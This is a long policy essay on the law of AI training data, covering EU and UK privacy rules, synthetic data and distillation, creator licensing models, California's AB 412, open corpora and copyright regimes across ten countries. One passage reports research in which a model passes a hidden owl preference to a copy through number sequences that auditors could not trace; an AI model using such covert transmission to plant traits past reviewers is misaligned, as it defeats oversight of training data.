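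The greater obstacle in Europe is data protection law. A company that trains on personal information needs one of the legal grounds listed in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company that can reach its users could ask for their consent, but many would refuse or ignore the request. Most developers instead claim a "legitimate interest", which does not require consent.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national privacy regulators, explained how this ground applies to scraping in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The guidelines do not cover a company's own customer data, but the same article of the GDPR governs it. A developer has to pass three tests. Its interest must be lawful, specific and real, such as building a conversational assistant. The personal data must be necessary,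 so the developer cannot rely on this ground if something less intrusive would work equally well. Its interest must also outweigh those of the people concerned, given what they could reasonably expect.

A social network can meet the last test more easily than a scraper can, because it can notify its users and let them object. Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts in 2024 after the Irish regulator intervened, and began in May 2025 after offering an objection form. But people mentioned in posts may have no account and never see the notice. Training on chats is harder to justify than training on public posts, because people tell chatbots things they would not publish. In 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms to allow training on chats unless the user opts out.

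The European Commission proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR to clarify the rules by recognising AI development as a possible legitimate interest. Member states removed it from their draft in spring 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* overstates the effect, because the ordinary legitimate-interest test would still apply. Barczentewicz (2026), whose think tank had supported the proposal, explains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that most of the article's wording moved to a recital. Developers would lose the clearer legal basis, and users would lose the unconditional right to object that the Commission had offered in exchange. In June the reform still had to go through the European Parliament.

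Sensitive information, such as a person's health or religion, is even harder to use legally. The GDPR bans its use unless a specific exception applies, and Jameson notes in *Mind the gap* that none fits model development neatly. The EDPB suggests that scraping might escape the ban if the developer did not mean to collect such data, could not easily have predicted that it would, operates like a search engine, and prevents the data from spreading. A company that trains on chats would find it hard to argue that it could not have predicted medical questions in them.

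### Why privacy law rewards a disclosure that copyright punishes

When a developer scrapes personal data and cannot contact everyone affected, the EDPB expects it to publish a notice identifying its sources. If a complete list would take disproportionate effort, the developer should list as many sources as it can and explain what it left out. The Board also recommends a searchable list of domain names and web addresses, with collection dates. The owner of a small blog would learn much more from this notice than from the AI Act's template, which asks only for the top 10% of crawled domains.

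Publishing a list of the sites it scraped would also help a developer defend its use of personal data. The law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* includes published scraping lists and opt-out tools among the safeguards that make it significantly easier to pass the balancing test. But a copyright owner could use the same list as evidence that the developer copied her site.

The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, which is $2 billion for the developer in the earlier example. Disclosure would add $225 million to its expected copyright liability, so on these figures disclosing has the lower expected cost once the chance of the maximum privacy fine exceeds about 11%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the guidelines are only a draft. Barczentewicz also complains that courts generally will not review such guidance. A developer that disagrees with the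 EDPB may have to wait until a regulator acts against it before it can go to court.

### What the British regulator obtained

British law uses almost the same legitimate interest test. In December 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, reported on a consultation with over 200 responses. Almond (2024), an ICO executive director, described "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data, in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*.

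The ICO also became stricter about whether scraping is necessary. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response*, evidence about alternatives such as licensing data directly from individuals seems to have influenced the regulator, which now expects developers to show why other ways of collecting data are unsuitable. As with the circularity problem in copyright, every working licence makes it harder to argue that scraping is necessary. The EDPB's advice to consider synthetic data could have the same effect.

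The ICO had already obtained changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, according to its *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026). Some of its interventions stopped companies from processing data until they could meet their legal obligations.

The ICO then reviewed 11 of the companies that build the underlying models, chosen by their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk data. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten of them had changed how they handle personal data or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The eleventh was xAI, whose review the ICO paused when it opened a formal investigation into the Grok chatbot (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

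The ten companies' commitments cover clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives details for only two companies. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes their data at each stage of building a model. Apple promised to add its training purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documents and its written assessment of legitimate interests.

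These changes are modest. Someone who reads Anthropic's new policy will understand better why the company might hold her data, but she still can't find out whether her blog is in the corpus. The ICO requires more than this, including a lawful basis, meaningful transparency, working rights for individuals and proof that safeguards materially reduce risk, according to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026). The regulator is monitoring whether the companies keep their promises. It also concedes that current training practices make it technically hard to comply with the law, and has raised the problem with the government. A regulator that thinks full compliance may be impossible is more likely to bargain than to impose large fines.

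### Synthetic data and distillation

A developer can have a model write the training text instead of getting it from authors or users. When the text comes from another, usually stronger, model, engineers call the process distillation. They call the model that writes the text the teacher and the model that learns from it the student.

Training a student model on text written by a teacher model reduces copyright risk in several ways. The student's developer does not have to copy the books and articles that the teacher learned from. American courts require a human author for copyright, so purely machine-written text probably has no owner who could sue over it. A model that learns from paraphrases also has fewer exact passages to memorise.

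But synthetic data only partly protects developers. Many make it by having a model rewrite a web page as a lesson or a set of questions, which requires copying the page first. A teacher model that has memorised a song can also pass the lyrics on to its student model, and GEMA could sue over the student's output as readily as over the teacher's.

Contracts are the main restriction on training a model with another model's output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models. Meta banned the use of Llama 3's output to improve other language models, then allowed it from Llama 3.1 on condition that the new model's name began with "Llama". DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that permits distillation, so developers can train on its output with permission. These terms bind only those who accept them, and someone who downloads a collection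 of other people's ChatGPT conversations may not have agreed to OpenAI's terms.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking its terms by distilling Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 32 billion tokens. Quartz reports that Meta trained a recent model on about 40 trillion, over a thousand times as many. Distillation on this scale cannot replace a scraped corpus, but it can teach a model already trained on one to write code or reason through problems.

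Synthetic data can also make up much of the main corpus. Microsoft reported in 2024 that synthetic data made up 40% of the training mix for Phi-4. Pleias, whose public summary earned the highest grades in Europe, trained its small Baguettotron and Monad models entirely on synthetic text it generated from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. It could name its sources without risk because Wikipedia's licence allows reuse.

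If a company distilled a rival's model against the rival's terms, the AI Act's template for public summaries of training data requires it to name that model if it is on the market and generated synthetic data used in training. An honest answer would give the rival evidence of a broken contract. The public has only the summary, but the rival may already have better evidence in its own logs, which record what each account requested.

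Distillation makes it even harder for authors to trace how their work is used. Suppose a teacher model was trained on the regional news site's articles and then generated thousands of questions and answers about local history, which another company used to train a student model. The student's developer can truthfully report that it never crawled the site. If the site's owner searches the student's training data for her sentences, she may find none, although some of the information in that data came from her reporters. To trace that information to her site, she would also need the teacher's records.

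Developers may not know where all their training data came from. DeepSeek said in 2025 that the web pages in its corpus contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not collected them deliberately. The text may not reveal which model wrote it, either. In 2025 researchers led by Alex Cloud gave a model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on them. The numbers never mentioned owls, but the rate at which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%. The effect appeared only when the two models started from the same or a closely matched model, so it would reveal little about most distillation between rival companies. Even so, an auditor reading the numbers would have found nothing to connect them with the model that wrote them.

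## Do these rules favour the largest developers?

Most alternatives to scraping require money or users, and a new company often lacks both. Copyright and disclosure rules therefore affect who can compete, as well as what developers reveal.

### How the law can help large companies

Suppose rightsholders offer the $200 million licence from the earlier example to two companies. One has 500 million users, so the licence costs it 40 cents a user. The other has a million users and would pay $200 for each. A flat fee keeps the second company out, but a fee set as a share of income, like the 30% GEMA proposed, would not, because a company with little income would owe little.

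Licences can also cost more than computing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of a disclosure bill, cites an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $63 million. *The Common Pile v0.1* cites estimates that paying the people who wrote a training corpus, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. These figures support the Justice Department's argument that only the largest companies could train models if they had to license everything.

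Liability is harder on small companies too. Anthropic could afford its settlement, whereas ROSS closed before its case ended. The AI Act's maximum fine is at least €15 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover, although the regulator has to keep fines proportionate.

An owner can also refuse to license its data. Before ROSS turned to contractors, it asked for a licence to Westlaw's content, and Westlaw refused. An exclusive licence would also shut out the buyer's rivals, but few have come to light. One was Disney's agreement with OpenAI, which was exclusive for one year. Even a non-exclusive deal can exclude competitors. In 2024, after signing with Google, Reddit blocked crawlers whose operators had not accepted its terms, and the news site 404 Media reported that Google was the only major search engine still showing new Reddit posts.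 Reddit denied that the Google deal was the reason for the block.

Google also owns YouTube. Google and OpenAI both transcribed YouTube videos to get text for their models, according to *New York Times* reporting quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)*. Google does not own the copyright in those videos, so it may have infringed the creators' rights, but the files are on its own servers, where no website can block its access. The Common Pile took only openly licensed videos from YouTube, which gave it about 470,000 hours of speech. Each new restriction on scraping makes Google's advantage more valuable, though copyright law did not create it.

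Having crawled the web early is less of an advantage than it seems, at least in the United States. A new company can still download Common Crawl's old archives, which hold many pages that sites have since closed to crawlers, and argue fair use as older companies do. But it cannot get closed pages that Common Crawl never collected.

### A market with one buyer

If the law leaves only a few large developers, creators have fewer buyers for their work. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, model the extreme case, with many creators and one AI company. The company wants to find X, the best answer to a user's question. Creator i produces work that differs from X by two kinds of error:

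s_i = X + ε_i + β_i η

Here ε_i is the creator's own error, and its variance, 1/h_i, falls as her effort, h_i, rises. Creators share the other error, η, which might be a fashion or a prejudice. How much of it each one picks up is measured by β_i, which is near zero for an original creator and high for an imitator. The company offers each creator a price per unit of effort, and she chooses how much effort to make, at a cost to her of (c/2)h_i². The company earns K, the precision of its combined estimate of X.

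In the model, if the AI company can use everything for free, it pays creators nothing and they make no effort. This result depends partly on the assumption that creators earn money only from the AI company, whereas novelists also sell books to readers.

Strict property rights do better, but creators still put in too little effort. Each unit of effort by a fully original creator adds one unit to K. She works until the cost of one more unit equals the price p, so her effort h equals p when c is 1. The total gain is then h − h²/2, which is greatest when h is 1. The company pays her p × h, which equals h², and keeps h − h², which is greatest when h is 0.5. As the only buyer, it buys half the efficient amount, because buying more would raise the price it pays for every unit.

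Imitative creators fall less far short of the efficient effort than original creators do. In a large market made up entirely of equally imitative creators, each makes about 79% of the efficient effort. The tenth report of the same news adds little, so the efficient effort is already low and the company gains little by cutting effort further. Dai and colleagues call the difference between original and imitative creators an "originality penalty". The term does not mean that the company pays original creators a lower price.

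They also criticise case-by-case fair use, though they do not model it. They argue that disagreements between judges, such as the one over Anthropic's and Meta's use of pirated books, leave developers and creators with little guidance, and that the cautious ones may hold back.

In a second version of the model, which runs over time, ordinary creators rely on AI more as it improves, so their work becomes more alike. The company then pays less for that work, and original creators may leave. If they do, no amount of imitative work can raise the AI's precision above a fixed ceiling. This result depends on the company paying everyone the same price. If it could pay original creators more, they would stay.

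The proposed remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all the creators together. The company pays a price per unit high enough to bring out the efficient effort, and lump-sum payments then divide the gain. Creators receive shares based on what their work contributed. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the intermediary has no running costs and nobody has a better alternative, the equations give these results for each fully original creator:

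| Arrangement | Effort | Creator's gain | Company's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The company sets the price | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Intermediary | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The creator's gain doubles, and the company earns as much as before. But the intermediary must know how original each creator is, which no real collective knows, and in the United States it would probably need an exemption from competition law. The model also has no competing developers, so it cannot show whether a copyright rule drives small developers out of the market. It suggests that creators should want small developers to survive, because a creator with several buyers can turn down a low price.

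### Would AB 412 have entrenched the largest companies?

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 412 in California in February 2025, and the Assembly passed it 45 to 16 that May, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The version before the Senate at the end of May 2026 would require developers to document every registered work they know is in their training data, make reasonable efforts to identify others, and record who owns each work.

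The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, called this impossible. The Copyright Office has no register that software can search in bulk, and a forum user may post a registered story without a copyright notice. EFF (2026) argued that the burden would "entrench the larger players". Mullin's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) added that large companies would hire lawyers and compliance teams, while some startups would not even try. Chudi Iregbulem, founder of a three-person music app, told senators on 8 June that the company would have to check every song its 10,000 users had ever played (transcript in CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

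At that hearing Bauer-Kahan accepted an amendment that removed the duty to catalogue works. Under the last text the California Legislature published, dated 30 June, a developer had to search its records only when an owner sent it registration numbers, and then had 30 days to report any matches. An owner could sue for $1,000 for each day of delay, unless the developer answered within 30 days of a warning.

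Supporters said the search was easy. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told senators that researchers published a method for finding near-identical files in 1993 and that storage companies sell such tools today. Opponents replied that software loose enough to recognise an altered copy will also produce false matches. Bauer-Kahan argued that most artists, unlike Taylor Swift, cannot afford to sue to find out whether a model was trained on their work.

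The bill had no exemption for small companies, but it exempted models trained only on free public datasets, on works licensed for training or on the developer's own works. A startup that trained only on a public dataset made from Common Crawl would have had no duties to copyright owners under the bill, even though such datasets are full of copyrighted articles. A startup that fine-tuned another company's model would have had to search only the records it held. Iregbulem's app might not have counted as generative AI, since it recommends music rather than making it. The burden would have fallen mainly on developers with large private corpora, so EFF's objection was much stronger against the May text than against the June one. A startup that crawled the web itself would still have had to build or buy a search tool.

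The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 12 votes to none, but the Appropriations Committee held it back on 13 August (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results*, 2026). The legislative session is now over (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026), so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

### Can a small developer compete with open data?

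A developer that uses only public-domain and openly licensed text avoids most of these costs. Compilers have built several collections for this purpose:

| Collection | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes | 30 mostly English sources, including research papers, code and old books |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 terabytes | More languages, much less English |
| KL3M | 3 terabytes | Almost entirely government documents |
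| Open License Corpus | 0.85 terabytes | 12 sources |

The Common Pile's compilers trained identical small models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 28 billion tokens from each collection. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat those trained on the other three on every benchmark, although the tests were in English, which put Common Corpus at a disadvantage. A model trained on FineWeb, a cleaned collection of mostly unlicensed web pages, did better than the Common Pile model on most tests. The Common Pile model did better on two tests of academic knowledge but worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because its training data contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports.

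The compilers then trained two larger models, called Comma, with seven billion parameters each. The version trained on a trillion tokens beat comparable models, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half the benchmarks. The version trained on two trillion tokens was competitive with the Llama 2 model of the same size, released in July 2023. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than both Comma models on most tests.

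Small models trained on openly licensed text can perform about as well as small models from 2023, which are far behind today's frontier models. Part of the gap comes from the smaller training budget, but the supply of text is also limited. To reach two trillion tokens, the compilers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Synthetic text could add to the supply, as it did for Pleias, but the compilers left it out because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license text generated by a model trained on unlicensed work.

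Open data looks more promising for small or specialised models. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on the Common Pile scored best among the open models of its size, though it trailed the Comma models. Developers can also add a few licences, which costs far less than licensing a frontier corpus. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch project that combined permissively licensed public text with material licensed specifically for its model.

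### What would rivals learn from disclosure?

A rival would learn little from the names of public datasets, since every developer knows about Common Crawl and Wikipedia. It would learn more from a list of licensed sources, because it could approach the same owners.

The proportions in which a developer mixes its sources are worth much more. US patents are the Common Pile's second-largest source, but patents are repetitive and unlike ordinary prose. Its compilers therefore trained a separate test model on each large source and gave more weight to the sources that produced better models. An automatic method for choosing the weights did not improve on theirs. Frontier developers' recipes, including their filters, come from far costlier experiments. However, a rival needs a lot of computing power to use such a recipe, so large competitors would gain more from one than startups would.

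Developers sometimes disclose valuable information while withholding less valuable information. Islam and Zaman examined 27 releases with publicly downloadable weights but largely closed training data and code. Fourteen adequately explained why the developer had processed its data as it did and ten described the methods, but only one adequately named its public datasets. Meta's Llama 3.1 report restored details about processing that the Llama 2 report had left out, but not the names of data sources. Some criteria may be harder to meet than others, but this pattern still fits a fear of lawsuits better than a fear of competitors.

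A rule like the EU's template, which requires developers to name their data sources but not to disclose the proportions they use, should do little to reduce the leading developers' competitive advantage or to help new companies.

### Do developers gain where enforcement is weak?

Chinese developers seem to have felt freer to use pirated books. DeepSeek disclosed in its 2024 paper on DeepSeek-VL that it had used about 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, whereas Meta's staff had agreed not to mention a similar source. In January 2025 Anna's Archive said it had given fast access to about 30 companies, most of them Chinese, but it was campaigning for looser copyright law and so had a reason to exaggerate.

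The saving on books is modest. At 130,000 tokens a book, DeepSeek's 1.04 million e-books contain about 135 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3. An American company could buy that many second-hand copies at $20 each for about $21 million, which is a lot for a startup but little for a frontier developer. The advantage is probably larger for news, photographs and film, which a developer often cannot buy without the owner's agreement.

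Weaker enforcement has not made Chinese developers more open overall. On Islam and Zaman's 24 criteria, DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases, and Alibaba's latest Qwen model scored 5. Google's latest Gemma scored 4, and all 27 releases averaged 5.2. DeepSeek became much better known over this period, which gave it more reason to worry about foreign lawsuits and competitors.

Chinese companies that sell abroad can also be sued there. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California over its video generator, although the studios may find it hard to collect damages from a company based in Shanghai.

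## How do other countries compare, and do developers train where the law is easiest?

A company that sells abroad, as MiniMax does, has to deal with more than one country's copyright law. But a country's copyright law generally applies to copying that happens there, and a developer can rent computers almost anywhere, so in principle it has some choice about which country's rules cover its training.

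The table compares ten jurisdictions. The proposals and bills in it are not law.

| Jurisdiction | May a developer train without permission? | Can owners opt out or claim payment? | What must developers disclose? | Enforcement and disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Sometimes, under fair use | No opt-out; payment through deals or lawsuits | A high-level summary, in California | Anthropic paid $1.5 billion; ROSS lost |
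| European Union | Yes, with lawful access and no opt-out | Opt-out, but no statutory payment | A public summary | GEMA won in Munich; the AI Office has questioned providers |
| United Kingdom | Only for non-commercial research | Owners can refuse or sell a licence | Nothing | Getty lost its main claim and appealed |
| Japan | Yes, within limits | Neither, in general | Nothing binding | Newspapers sued Perplexity over its answers |
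| Singapore | Yes, with lawful access | Neither | Nothing | No known ruling on training |
| China | No clear exception | Owners can refuse | Details of the data, to regulators on request | Rulings on generated images of Ultraman |
| India | No clear exception | Proposal: payment, no opt-out | Nothing yet | The news agency ANI sued OpenAI |
| Australia | No mining exception | Owners can refuse; other models under study | Nothing specific to training data | Cheaper claims for small owners under study |
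| South Korea | Uncertain, under a fair use clause | Proposal: use first, pay later | No summary of training data | Broadcasters sued Naver |
| Brazil | No clear exception | Bill: owners could refuse or be paid | Bill: a summary of protected works | *Folha* settled with OpenAI |

*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* analyzes 40 laws, rulings and official documents, mainly from the EU and the United States, and finds that none creates a general duty for developers to acknowledge the authors whose works they used.

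### Japan and Singapore

Japan's Article 30-4 took effect in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. Whether it covers a particular copy depends on the copy's purpose and how much the copy harms the copyright owner.

An exception in Japanese copyright law lets developers copy works without permission if they don't intend anyone to "enjoy" the expression in them. Suppose a developer copies 100,000 pages of manga so that a model can learn how drawings relate to captions. It needs no permission, because nobody reads the copies as comics. If it then fine-tunes the model on 200 pages by one artist so that the model will draw her characters, it intends people to enjoy her expression, and the exception no longer applies. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs drew this line in guidance published in 2024. Copying an artist's general style is still allowed, because copyright does not protect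 style.

The harm test gives some owners a limited way to refuse. It protects databases sold for analysis. The Agency's guidance, which does not bind judges, suggests that the exception may also not cover a developer that bypasses a site's crawler block when there are signs that the owner plans to sell the material as a dataset. The owner of the regional news site would therefore gain little in Japan by just blocking GPTBot in robots.txt, but she might gain protection if she also prepared her archive for sale.

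Article 30-4 does not require developers to have lawful access to the works they train on. The Agency tells developers not to collect data from sites they know host pirated works, and warns that those who do are more likely to be liable if their model's output infringes.

Japanese copyright owners have mostly complained about outputs. *Yomiuri*, *Nikkei* and *Asahi*, three large newspapers, sued Perplexity in August 2025 over articles it used in its answers. That October, a trade group for publishers and studios asked OpenAI to stop training its Sora video generator on members' works, arguing that copying during training may infringe when the outputs closely resemble those works. In December 2025, the government consulted on a voluntary code under which developers would publish an outline of their training data or explain why they hadn't.

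Singapore's 2021 copyright act permits copying for "computational data analysis", including by companies, and a contract cannot override that permission. But the developer needs lawful access to the material, so it cannot bypass a paywall. It may share its copies with others only for verifying its results or for joint research. A company that relies on this exception can therefore name its sources but cannot publish the corpus, which limits how far outsiders can check it.

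### China, South Korea and Brazil

China has no general exception for training. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services require providers to use data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. If regulators ask, a provider must tell them the source, size and types of its training data. A technical document for providers recommends, but does not require, that they publish a summary of the protected material in their corpora and let outsiders ask about it. Regulators can therefore learn much more about a corpus than authors can.

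The best-known Chinese cases involve Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable for Ultraman images its service generated, and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). The court did not order the company to delete Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not trained the model.

South Korea has a fair use clause similar to the American one. Three broadcasters sued the internet company Naver in January 2025 for training on their news, and that December a presidential committee proposed letting developers use works first and pay later. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would let copyright owners refuse commercial training on their works or charge for it, and the bill then went to the lower house.

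### India's proposal to make licences compulsory

In a working paper published on 8 December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed replacing negotiation with a single licence for all developers. The Takshashila Institution (2025), an Indian think tank, says the committee found no clear exception for data mining or training in Indian law. The committee rejected both the free exception that technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing that creators preferred, according to the IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

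Under the proposal from India's DPIIT committee, a developer could train on any work it had lawfully accessed. Owners could not opt out (Bansal, 2025, *DPIIT Committee Proposes Mandatory AI Licensing Model With Royalties And No Opt-Out*). The developer would owe nothing until it launched a commercial product (Free Press Journal, 2025, *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model*). It would then pay a collective body chosen by the government, which would pass the money on to owners.

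A startup in Bengaluru could therefore train on a newspaper's open archive without finding the publisher, and pay only once it had customers. This would avoid a flat fee that shuts out small companies. Like the statutory licence that Peukert prefers, it would also remove most of the legal risk of disclosure. Developers would still have reason to hide pirated books, because the licence would not cover those books.

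The committee favoured royalties based on revenue, which give a developer no reason to understate how many works it used. But the collective would still need that information to divide the money accurately. Without it, the collective might have to pay according to something like book sales, which would favour famous authors over obscure ones whose work was equally useful for training.

The Takshashila Institution's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026) argues that India's plan to charge AI companies royalties for training on copyrighted content would slow innovation and fail creators. The institution prefers an opt-out for public material and commercial licences for private datasets. The title of Scaria (2026), *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?*, raises another objection. *DPIIT proposes licensing fee for AI companies that train on copyrighted content* notes that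 the plan bypasses the question of whether training infringes copyright. If an Indian court decided that it does not, the royalty would look much more like a tax. By May 2026 the government had released only the first part of its own paper on the plan.

### Why Britain gave up its opt-out plan

The British plan for an exception with an opt-out drew 11,520 responses, many based on template letters. Creators thought an opt-out would not work in practice, while some AI developers and researchers complained that the plan would still leave British law stricter than other countries' laws. When the UK Government dropped the plan in March 2026, it said it had limited evidence on how copyright affects AI development and would collect more.

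Parliament had also required an economic assessment of four options: doing nothing, requiring licences for all training, creating an exception without an opt-out, and creating one with an opt-out. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK government put no monetary value on any option and chose none. It expects an exception without an opt-out to help AI companies most, but thinks this could weaken the incentive to create new work.

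The assessment cites a survey by an artists' collecting society in which only 22% said developers had used their work for training and 63% were unsure. It also cites a musicians' survey in which 99% said someone had scraped their work without consent. Neither survey measures how much work developers actually used, because respondents could not inspect the training data. But the 63% figure is useful evidence of how little artists know about the use of their work.

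Under the strictest option, which is close to the EU's template, developers would have to describe the types and amount of their data, list public datasets and identify their crawlers. According to the assessment, listing every copyrighted work would probably not be feasible, and requiring proprietary detail could lead developers to delay or avoid releasing models in Britain.

For now the government plans to develop best practice with industry. In its August 2026 reply to Phelan's petition, it left open a statutory duty, but only if the information would be useful to creators and the duty would be workable and proportionate for developers. It is still asking what creators need to know and what developers could reasonably provide. In October, after a government reorganisation, the House of Commons culture committee had to ask which minister was responsible for AI and copyright, and when a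 promised review of creators' control over their work would appear.

Britain may get some transparency about training data without passing its own law, because the large AI companies operating there have to publish summaries for the EU and California. British authors can read those summaries, which don't list individual books.

### Does permissive law make developers more open?

Some of the most open developers work under permissive laws. Japan's National Institute of Informatics leads the LLM-jp project, which released a 172-billion-parameter model and its training corpus in December 2024. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, published the training data sources for its first SEA-LION language models and the share of tokens from each.

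But these are publicly funded projects, and similar ones publish just as much where the law is less certain. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released the Dolma corpus and the OLMo models trained on it while authors were suing OpenAI and Meta. The Swiss universities behind Apertus also named their datasets. None of these organisations depends on selling a frontier model, which seems to explain their openness better than national copyright law does.

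Disclosure by commercial developers is more mixed. Sea AI Lab, part of the Singaporean internet company Sea, named the datasets for its Sailor models in 2024. But it built them on Alibaba's Qwen, and Alibaba had not disclosed Qwen's training data in similar detail. Later SEA-LION models also build on other companies' models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. In Japan, the retailer Rakuten built a model on one of Mistral's. An accurate list of the data that Sea or Rakuten added would not cover the data the original developer used.

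Weaker enforcement has not made Chinese companies more open overall either. Any company that sells its models abroad still faces competitors and foreign lawsuits.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 for copying millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability had its headquarters in London but trained the model on computers it rented from Amazon in the United States. Getty had no evidence of training in Britain, and it dropped the training claim in June 2025, near the end of the trial. It also dropped a claim about the model's output after Stability blocked the prompts in question.

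Getty then relied on a British rule against importing infringing copies. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that training Stable Diffusion in Britain would have infringed, so the model was an infringing copy and Stability could not lawfully import it.

In November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument. She held that an intangible thing such as a model could be an "article", but that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over its watermarks, which had appeared in some generated images.

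If the ruling stands, a developer can train abroad on unlicensed works and sell the result in Britain, provided the weights do not contain copies of them. That condition could matter for language models, because a British judge who found that one had memorised protected text, as the Munich court did in GEMA's case, might treat the model as an infringing copy. Getty's appeal, which Pinsent Masons previewed in November 2026, cannot settle whether training in Britain would infringe, because Getty abandoned that claim. Getty is still pursuing a claim over training in the United States, where it refiled its suit in California in August 2025.

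Britain could close the gap by requiring any model sold there to meet British copyright standards, as Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act is meant to do for Europe. The UK assessment considers this, but warns that some developers would rather withdraw their models than buy licences. It cites Meta, which held back a Llama model from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. It also acknowledges that the EU's transparency rules had not caused companies to leave.

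### Have developers moved training because of copyright?

The UK government knows of no frontier model trained in a British data centre, and says that current law "effectively prohibits" such training. That is good evidence that copyright is an obstacle, but it doesn't show that it is the main reason developers train elsewhere.

British companies' share of notable AI models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24, and to zero in 2025. British copyright law did not become stricter over that period, and it gained its exception for non-commercial research in 2014. The law may have started to matter more when developers began copying much of the web, but the assessment also mentions the availability of computing power and the cost of energy. About a third of British AI startups say they are considering moving. Over 25% cite funding or access to a bigger market, and just over 10% cite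 regulation, which covers much more than copyright.

A company can also move its copying without moving its staff. Frontier developers employ people in Britain to design models that they train elsewhere, work worth about £2 billion in 2024 according to the assessment. Britain therefore loses some data centres because of strict copyright law, but it can still keep the researchers.

Japan is a better test of whether copyright law decides where companies train. If it did, the leading American developers would have an obvious reason to train there and escape the risk of heavy damages at home, but none is known to have moved its frontier training to Japan.

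A rough calculation shows that electricity prices alone would not stop developers from training abroad. A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240 million kilowatt-hours. If power cost eight cents more per kilowatt-hour in Japan, the run would cost $19 million more. The developer in the earlier example expects $90 million in liability for silently copying 500,000 works, so on those figures it should move. But a cluster of that size costs billions of dollars to build, and a developer that already has one in Texas would have to find another. It would also have to crawl, store and clean its data abroad, because copies on its American computers would still be subject to American law.

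The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips. Some of those data centres are in Singapore, where copyright law also permits training, so training there doesn't by itself show that a company was seeking lenient rules.

### Australia's investment dispute

Australia offers the closest thing to a documented case of copyright affecting where a company trains. In October 2025, the Attorney-General's Department ruled out a text and data mining exception that technology companies had requested. Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) describes a Treasury briefing note, first reported by the *Australian Financial Review*, on Anthropic's proposed US$15 billion investment, which included model development and data centres.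 The note said the investment was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings".

According to the note, Anthropic wanted to know what it would owe copyright owners, including the "long tail" of small ones who would be hard to find and license from individually. It did not ask for an outright exemption. *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reports that the company wanted to be able to train legally in Australia before its stock market listing.

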